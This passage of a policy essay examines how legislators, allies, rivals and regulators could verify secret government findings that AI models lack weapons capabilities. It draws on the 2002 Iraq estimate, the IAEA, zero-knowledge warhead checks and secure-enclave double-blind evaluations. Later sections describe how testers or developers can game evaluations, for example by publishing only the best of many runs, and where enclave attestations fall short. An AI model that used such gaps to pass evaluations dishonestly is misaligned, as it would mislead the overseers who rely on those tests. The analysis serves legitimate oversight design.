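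The intelligence committees have formal ways to release secrets over the president's objection. In the Senate, the committee votes, and if the president objects within five days, the full Senate decides. The House committee first used its own procedure in 2018, to publish a memo by its Republican staff about FBI surveillance of a former adviser to the Trump campaign. President Trump did not object to its release. When the Democrats wrote a rebuttal, the White House at first refused to release it, and a redacted version came out about two weeks later.

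A joint statement by a committee's chair and its senior opposition member would be better evidence than a hint from either. Each has a political reason to expose the other's mistakes, so their agreement means more than agreement between two agencies with the same superior. They could say how many tests they had read about, whether any tester disagreed, and whether the agency had refused any of their requests, without describing any test questions.

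### Britain's committee

Ordinary members of the British Parliament have no comparable right to read secret files. Parliament relies on the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both houses and are bound by the Official Secrets Act. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair.

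The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questions the intelligence agencies in private and publishes reports. The prime minister can require it to remove passages that would harm the agencies' work, but each report must disclose whether anything has been removed, and asterisks usually mark the cuts. Ministers can also withhold some sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can affect when reports are published. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after a general election.

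More legislators can read classified material in the United States than in Britain, but Britain's small, cross-party intelligence committee has a regular way to tell the public what it concluded. That committee might not cover AI tests, because it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies. UK AISI is part of the science ministry, which a different parliamentary committee oversees.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

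In September 2002 President George W. Bush's administration was asking Congress to authorise war with Iraq, but the intelligence agencies had written no current joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. Senators on the Intelligence Committee demanded one. The agencies took about three weeks to produce a classified document of more than 90 pages, dated 1 October. On 4 October the CIA published a much shorter public version. The House voted 296 to 133 to authorise force on 10 October, and the Senate followed early the next morning, 77 to 23.

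The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two documents. Its report of July 2004 describes these differences, among others:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | "We judge" and "we assess" mark opinions | Many of the same opinions appear as facts |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons, but the agencies had "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons, without the admission |
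| Drones | Meant for delivering biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagreed | No disagreement |
| Biological weapons | Several possible means of delivery | The same, with a warning of possible use against the US homeland |

The public version also concealed which agencies had dissented over the aluminum tubes. The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

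Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, had read the classified text and pressed the CIA to release more of it. On 7 October the agency declassified its view that Iraq seemed, for now, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but might become much less constrained if it expected an American attack. This weakened the case for war, and the public learned of it before the vote because Graham had used his access. He voted against the authorisation.

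The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides responsible for the secure copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. More senators later claimed to have read the document, so the exact number is uncertain. Members had only ten days to read it, and most aides could not read it for them.

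The classified version was also wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged skepticism. A 2008 report by the Senate committee, which most of its Republicans opposed, found that officials' public statements had often left out the agencies' doubts.

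A member who read all 90 pages of the estimate would have found the dissents but would still have seen most agencies agree that Iraq had banned weapons. A careful member would have become less confident without learning the truth. Members who did not read the estimate gained nothing from their right of access. They depended on whoever wrote the public version, who determined how certain the case looked through choices about words such as "we judge" and about which dissents to mention.

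An agency that summarises its AI tests can also leave out dissent. If NNSA's classified report on a model described one laboratory's objection and the public statement did not, voters and most members of Congress would believe that everyone had agreed. A legislature can guard against this by asking the dissenters to approve the sentence that describes their view, or by having its own staff with security clearances compare the statement with the report before publication.

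The comparison with Iraq has limits, because the 2002 estimate claimed that a danger existed, while a rule-out claims that one doesn't. Dropping caveats from the estimate made Iraq look more threatening, but dropping them from a rule-out would make a model look safer. The agencies in 2002 tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons. A careless tester makes the opposite mistake and treats it as a sign that a model is harmless.

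The Iraq vote had a fixed date, and troops later searched the suspected weapons sites. An assessment that rules out a danger usually requires no vote, so members of Congress have less reason to visit the secure room, and an error may never come to light. Few members read the classified Iraq estimate in 2002, when they were deciding whether to go to war, and even fewer may read a classified report that concludes nothing needs to be done.

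### Letters about secret AI testing

Members of both parties objected in 2026 when the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Sen. Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the first letter on 30 June, asking the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings helped American developers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

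Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Their letter asked which agencies evaluate models, by what standards, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. It did not mention the halted reports. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format suits a weapons assessment because it requires officials to separate what they must keep secret from what they could publish.

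On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China, gave the Commerce Secretary until 1 September to justify blocking the reports. Most of his letter concerned Chinese models. According to the Associated Press, the center was still not publishing in November.

None of these letters could compel an answer. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) shows that officials can easily ignore the minority party. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. She also complained that the Energy Department was unresponsive, and gave both departments until 6 November to reply. The announcement does not identify which requests concerned AI, but Commerce runs CAISI and Energy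 runs NNSA.

Democrats, now in the minority, will control both chambers of Congress from January. After November's elections, they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their committees will be able to issue subpoenas, but the administration can contest them, and a dispute over classified records could last months.

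### Bills on disclosure, audits and notification

The broadest proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget. CAISI's duties would have included evaluating AI systems and writing voluntary standards. Being written into law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a duty to evaluate models does not oblige it to publish the results.

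*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors split most of it into 11 smaller bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved the part on CAISI in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

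The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to BillTrack50, it would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, undergo yearly independent audits and issue a report before releasing a new model. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers continuously. These rules could help outsiders judge Anthropic's decisions on CB-2, because the company holds the evidence, but would do little to help them judge nuclear tests, whose results NNSA holds.

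The bill has been in committee since its introduction, and its sponsors may no longer agree on it. Trahan is rewriting it to let states keep stricter laws, which the original would have overridden. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes. By 26 November, Trahan had published an outline but no text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

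The AI Incident Reporting Act deals most directly with what Congress would learn. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 25 June. Developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In the most serious cases, the department would have to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill includes protections for classified details. In October the White House also told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a process that sends those reports to federal officials.

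Moran's bill covers alarms, so a developer that decided its model was below a threshold would have nothing to report. The bill could still make rule-outs more credible by making alarms harder to hide. In the invented example from earlier, a legal duty that cut the share of alarms announced as rule-outs from 30 to 5 percent would lower the chance that a ruled-out model is dangerous from 10.6 to 6.2 percent. The duty would have less effect on nuclear tests, where the agency may be the only one to know that an alarm has gone off.

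The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast, an incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing. A laboratory test in which a model designed a weapon would therefore not qualify. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress begins.

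Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse in early January. Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026) reported that Congress had three weeks of session after Thanksgiving, with government funding and the annual defense bill still unfinished. The defense bill could include a much smaller measure, such as a requirement that NNSA report yearly to the armed services committees on its AI tests, with a public summary. Those committees write the bill and already oversee the agency.

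### The new Congress

Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has the firmest plan for a hearing. MeriTalk reports that one of the committee's first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Hassan announced the hearing alongside GAO's report on chatbots and attack plans, so it may not cover secret weapons tests. Lau and colleagues write that Democrats also intend to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

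Senator Mark Warner may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). He has proposed a process led by NIST for testing and verifying AI models. As chairman, he could ask what intelligence about foreign weapons programs the testers had used. Most new laws will still need some Republican votes, because ending a filibuster takes 60 senators. They will also need the president's signature, because Democrats lack the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto.

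Democrats have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule one out in the House, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because it would take subjects away from their committees. Chris Van Hollen, the main advocate of a joint committee of both houses, lost the Senate leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the proposal.

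From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, oversaw both the nuclear weapons program and civilian nuclear power. It had expert staff and a legal right to be kept informed, so its members did not have to assemble the evidence from several committees. Critics came to believe it promoted the industry and the agency it supervised, and Congress eventually divided its work among other committees. A joint committee on AI could likewise see the company's evidence and NNSA's together, but it would need members willing to disagree publicly with the testers.

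## Other governments and verification without disclosure

A foreign government that doubts a secret US assessment ruling out a weapons risk from an AI model usually can't ask to read the file, as a member of Congress could, because its officials have no US clearance and no American committee has to listen to them. It still has to decide whether to allow the model on its market and how much to worry about its neighbours' weapons programs.

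Foreign governments have more reason for suspicion than American voters do. When US officials declare an American model harmless, they help American companies sell it abroad. A rule-out also covers only what other people might do with the model, not what the US government's own weapons laboratories do with it, which may be what a rival most wants to know.

In the invented example from earlier sections, 20 of 100 models are dangerous. An outsider who trusts the testers but doesn't know how good their test is puts the chance of danger after a rule-out at 11.1 percent. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is an even chance that officials would announce a rule-out whatever the test showed. It would expect them to clear, on average, 14.5 of the 20 dangerous models and 76 of the 80 harmless ones, so a rule-out would lower its estimate only from 20 to 16 percent. If the government were certain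 that officials would always announce a rule-out, its estimate would stay at 20 percent.

A government that reads the assessment may itself run the kind of weapons program that the threshold describes. According to the invented attestation for Kestrel 3, the model would save a state program one to three months on two technical problems. Norway might find that estimate reassuring, but North Korea would learn from it that the model was worth trying, and officials can't publish it to only one country.

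An alarm is even more useful to such a program because it identifies a model worth stealing. This gives officials a security reason to keep alarms secret, so other governments can infer less from the absence of one.

### Allies

Friendly governments can test a model together. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release, including on biological tasks. They have also worked in parallel. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how each institute tested several versions of the company's safeguards under a separate agreement. Separate agreements make the British view more independent, since UK AISI doesn't need American permission to examine the model. UK AISI is also experienced, having assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025,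 according to Hurel and colleagues.

Two institutes can disagree about a model because they tested it differently. UK AISI and its Singaporean counterpart led an international exercise on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The participants focused on testing methods rather than scores, because earlier exercises had found that small changes in method could greatly change the outcome. The exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, not weapons, but the same problem would arise if a British and an American team gave a model different tools or different amounts of time on a biology task.

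US law tightly restricts the sharing of nuclear data with other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Congress loosened the rule in the 1950s, but the United States may still share warhead design information only with an ally that has already made substantial progress on its own weapons. Britain has received such information since 1958 under the Mutual Defence Agreement, and in 2024 the two governments removed the agreement's expiry date. Other NATO members get some nuclear information for military planning, but not designs.

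NNSA could therefore show its tests of Claude to the designers at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who could grade the model's answers against their own data. Because they work for a different government, their agreement would mean more than a second opinion from another US laboratory. However, the two weapons programs have exchanged designs for more than 60 years and may share blind spots. Britain would also need American permission to pass on what it learned, and without it a British minister who was convinced by the tests could not show Parliament the evidence. UK AISI would have no automatic right to see the material.

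Even marking an answer right or wrong can disclose a secret. In the 1970s American officials wanted to help French warhead designers without openly breaking the Atomic Energy Act. The political scientist Richard Ullman reported in 1989 that the French described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, a practice known as "negative guidance". A list of which Claude answers NNSA had marked correct would disclose secrets in the same way. This may be one reason the agency gives Anthropic only summary figures.

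An ally that wants to run its own tests first needs access to the model. The US export control order of June 2026, which took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, could have prevented that access. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) describes the order as an instruction to deny foreign nationals access. Read literally, it would have applied to British government testers. The administration has also influenced who gets new models early. The law firm briefing *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) cites reports that officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of users.

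It is unclear whether the unpublished US framework for testing new models restricts sharing them abroad (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, allied testers would have to wait for the publicly released models, whose safeguards could hide the abilities they wanted to measure.

### Regulators

Under the AI Act, the European Union can require evidence from any company that sells a general-purpose AI model there, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. It can request documents and, if those are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

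National security exceptions limit these powers in two ways. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a version built only for a weapons laboratory. The code of practice's exception for national security laws could keep even NNSA's summary figures on Claude from the Commission. The Commission has no power over NNSA.

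The AI Office could instead commission its own tests. For chemical and biological weapons it could recruit European specialists, who would not need American secrets. For nuclear weapons it would have to turn to France, the only EU member that has them. French secrecy laws would bind French weapons designers, so the other 26 governments would have to trust France instead of the United States. That could still help, because France has its own commercial and military interests and would gain little by repeating an American mistake.

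Governments need less help assessing models that anyone can download. They can remove the safeguards and test the model on their own secret questions for as long as they like, without telling its developer. Rival governments can do this too, so the problem of trusting another country's finding that a model lacks dangerous capabilities is greatest for closed models.

### Rivals

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to show each other evidence. After a summit in September 2026, both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI)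 Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue".

An incident channel is for reporting problems, so it would never carry a rule-out. The dialogue might be more useful. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If each side learned how long the other tests a model and who does the testing, it could estimate how much to trust the other's rule-outs.

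The reported result of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen was an agreement on a different subject, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that President Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit, held there at the same time, that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. An international inspection body for AI is therefore unlikely for now.

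Rival governments have compared testing methods before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve it for years, partly because Washington doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring their own instruments and measure one of its explosions. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules that did not require either side to reveal how its warheads worked, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

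### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tells governments whether other countries are using nuclear material peacefully, based on evidence that most governments never see. Its inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium that a country declares, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The agency must protect the commercial and technical secrets it learns. It gives its members a restricted yearly report and publishes a short statement of conclusions.

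The statement's wording depends on how widely the inspectors could look. If a country has accepted only the standard inspections, the agency concludes at most that the country's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the country has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, the agency can conclude that *all* of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. AI testers could adopt similar fixed phrases, so that "below the threshold" always meant that they had tested the model without its safeguards.

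Inspections limited to declared nuclear material can miss a secret weapons program, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center and found no diversion of the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on nuclear weapons, partly in buildings at the same site that the inspectors did not visit. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency's members drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access to information and sites.

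Governments have also rejected the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions when it was right. On 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney, who had access to secret US intelligence, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The American search after the invasion supported ElBaradei's conclusion.

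Iran complained that it could not examine the evidence against it. Member states gave the IAEA documents that suggested Iran had worked on a warhead, but some did not allow the agency to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. When the agency published a detailed account in 2011, Iran dismissed it as politically motivated. In June 2025 the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation.

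Countries under nuclear inspection can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced ones. This power gives countries some control over who checks them, much as a government agency can deny an auditor a security clearance.

Governments with no stake in a dispute still take the IAEA's conclusions seriously, because its inspectors come from many countries and visit sites in person. An international team could test AI models for biological risks in a similar way. Tests of their nuclear abilities would be harder to share, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons to help others acquire them. When Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003 and 2004, the agency relied on experts from nuclear-armed states to examine the warhead drawings Libya had bought. An international panel testing an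 AI model's nuclear abilities would face the same restriction, and most of the world would again depend on a few governments.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms control researchers have looked for ways to verify a secret object without revealing the secret. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors need to know that the containers hold real warheads, but the country can't let them see the design.

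One solution is an information barrier. A machine measures the radiation from a warhead's container, compares it with agreed values such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such systems from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into use. The warhead's owner has to be sure that the machine doesn't store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't show green every time. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder for both sides to check.

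The three researchers proposed a method that avoids recording the secret at all, published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the simplest version, an inspector wants to know whether a test item is identical to a reference warhead:

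1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead that is almost certainly real, for example one taken from a deployed missile.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the owner prepares two sets of detectors. Each set already carries a "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image, with a high count wherever the warhead blocks many neutrons and a low count wherever it lets them through.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which item.
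4. The owner shines a neutron beam through both items onto the detectors. If an item matches the negative, the two counts add up to the same total everywhere, and the inspector sees a flat, featureless image.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,200, and a genuine warhead lets 700 neutron counts through at one detector. The owner loads that detector with 500 counts beforehand. A genuine warhead brings it to about 1,200, with random variation of about 35 (√1,200). A fake that let 900 through would bring it to 1,400, far outside that range. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees only the number both sides agreed on, so learns nothing about the design.

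A dishonest owner could prepare a negative that matched the fake, but the inspector might then use it with the real warhead and see a mismatch. The owner would escape detection half the time in one round, but only about 3 percent of the time over five rounds. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

The original proposal relied on computer simulations, and Sandia National Laboratories explored it in a tabletop exercise in September 2014. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) reported testing a version with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Instead of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, and recorded the neutrons as bubbles in seven liquid-filled detectors. They tested one item identical to the reference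 and four with altered patterns, ten times each. The method could confirm the matching item without revealing its pattern and detect significant differences.

They also calculated that in a larger inspection of ten items, an owner who had faked nine would escape detection at most 19 percent of the time, if a mismatched pair had a 10 percent chance of passing by accident. A second independent round would reduce that to less than 4 percent.

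The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it is far from a working inspection. The method also depends on the reference warhead being genuine. If it is fake, the inspector learns only that all the items are identical. AI testers usually have no comparable reference.

### Secret tests on secret models

Computer scientists have a similar problem with AI tests. The tester doesn't want the developer to see the questions, and the developer doesn't want the tester to copy the model. They can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. Such a test works roughly as follows:

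1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise its signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software inside, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs the fingerprint.
3. The developer and the tester each compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed to run. If it matches, they send in the model and the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
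4. The program runs the questions through the model, while the chip encrypts everything in memory.
5. The enclave sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them, and then shuts down and destroys its keys.

Both sides have to know what the program does, or it could secretly copy the questions to the developer. But part of a developer's code may be a trade secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which each side can hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.

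Two earlier trials used material that was already public. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), describes a prototype they built at the University of Cambridge. In 2026 Google DeepMind let the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, test a commercial model with secret prompts. AVERI's prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons.

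| Trial | Model | Test | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, an old public model | Five rows of a public biology dataset | NVIDIA chip on Microsoft's cloud |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Compressed version of the public model Llama 3.1 8B | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Amazon's cloud, without graphics chips |
| Google DeepMind and AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused MLCommons prompts, some on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | NVIDIA chip on Google's cloud |
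| Google DeepMind and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts on harmful content in Singapore | NVIDIA chip on Google's cloud |

The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not show that two organisations would trust the method with assets they actually wanted to protect.

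The Cambridge prototype goes further. Its enclave produces one overall score and a signed record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log. When people later use the model through a similar enclave, they receive proof that their answers come from the version that was tested. Such a system would let outsiders check whether the Claude model on sale is the one NNSA examined, which they can't do now.

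The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, because Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics chips. At that speed, it would take more than 12 days to produce two million tokens, the limit in Anthropic's longer RNA test of Mythos 5.1. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics chip, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive.

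Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Trask and colleagues say that using them reduces computing power by less than 5 percent. The Google trials used one such chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. As a next step, Trask and colleagues propose connecting enclaves across a large cluster.

The 2026 trials protected real secrets on both sides. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, and Google could not see the prompts. But Trask and colleagues report no scores, and the trial with AVERI tested how the model responded to dangerous or abusive requests, not whether it could give uplift to a weapons program. Trask and colleagues also admit that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some was proprietary, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. They admit too that outsiders could not rebuild every piece of the operating system to check its fingerprint,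 and that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to vouch for the test. In the usual design, stealing the questions would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to conspire, and neither would have much reason to. In this trial, the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions.

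Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), suggests using double-blind evaluations for highly sensitive tests, including those by government bodies. US officials have started to explore the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March and named national security among the possible reasons for keeping models or test questions confidential. The announcement covers planned research rather than trial results. NNSA would have to run any test involving Restricted Data on computers approved for that data, not on a commercial cloud.

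### What a signed result proves

A signed record can prove which test ran on which model and what score came out, but not that the test was good. In the invented example, a foreign government that suspected officials of announcing rule-outs regardless of the results put the chance of danger at 16 percent. If a signed record removed that suspicion, the government's estimate would fall to 11.1 percent, the same as that of an outsider who trusts the testers. It would fall no further because the record does not include the catch rate.

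The signature also doesn't cover work done outside the enclave. Much of the evidence on weapons comes from experts who question a model for days and grade its answers by hand. An enclave could record their conversations, but it can't certify that the experts were skilled or tried hard.

A developer or agency could also run a test many times and publish only the best result, even though every run might be genuine. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard before publishing the top score. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree that the log will include every run, even failures, and that the program will accept only a question set and a threshold whose fingerprints the agency published beforehand. A foreign government could then see, without reading the questions, that the agency had not made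 the test easier for the next model.

Rivals would also have to trust the chip. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American companies, and Chinese officials might suspect that Washington could make them sign a false record. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on the signature they trust. That makes a false result harder to produce but adds places where the secrets could leak. If each of three systems had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking the questions, the chance of at least one leak would be 14 percent. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. NNSA is also unlikely to load questions about warheads onto a Chinese chip.

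Close allies could use the same hardware to help measure the catch rate. Britain could secretly train a model to know something only a warhead designer should know, then submit it with several harmless models to NNSA's test in an enclave. Neither government would see the other's material, but Britain would learn whether the test had caught the dangerous model. Ten such trials would give only a rough estimate and would require building and guarding ten dangerous models. Only a country with its own nuclear weapons could do this without spreading the secrets it was trying to protect.
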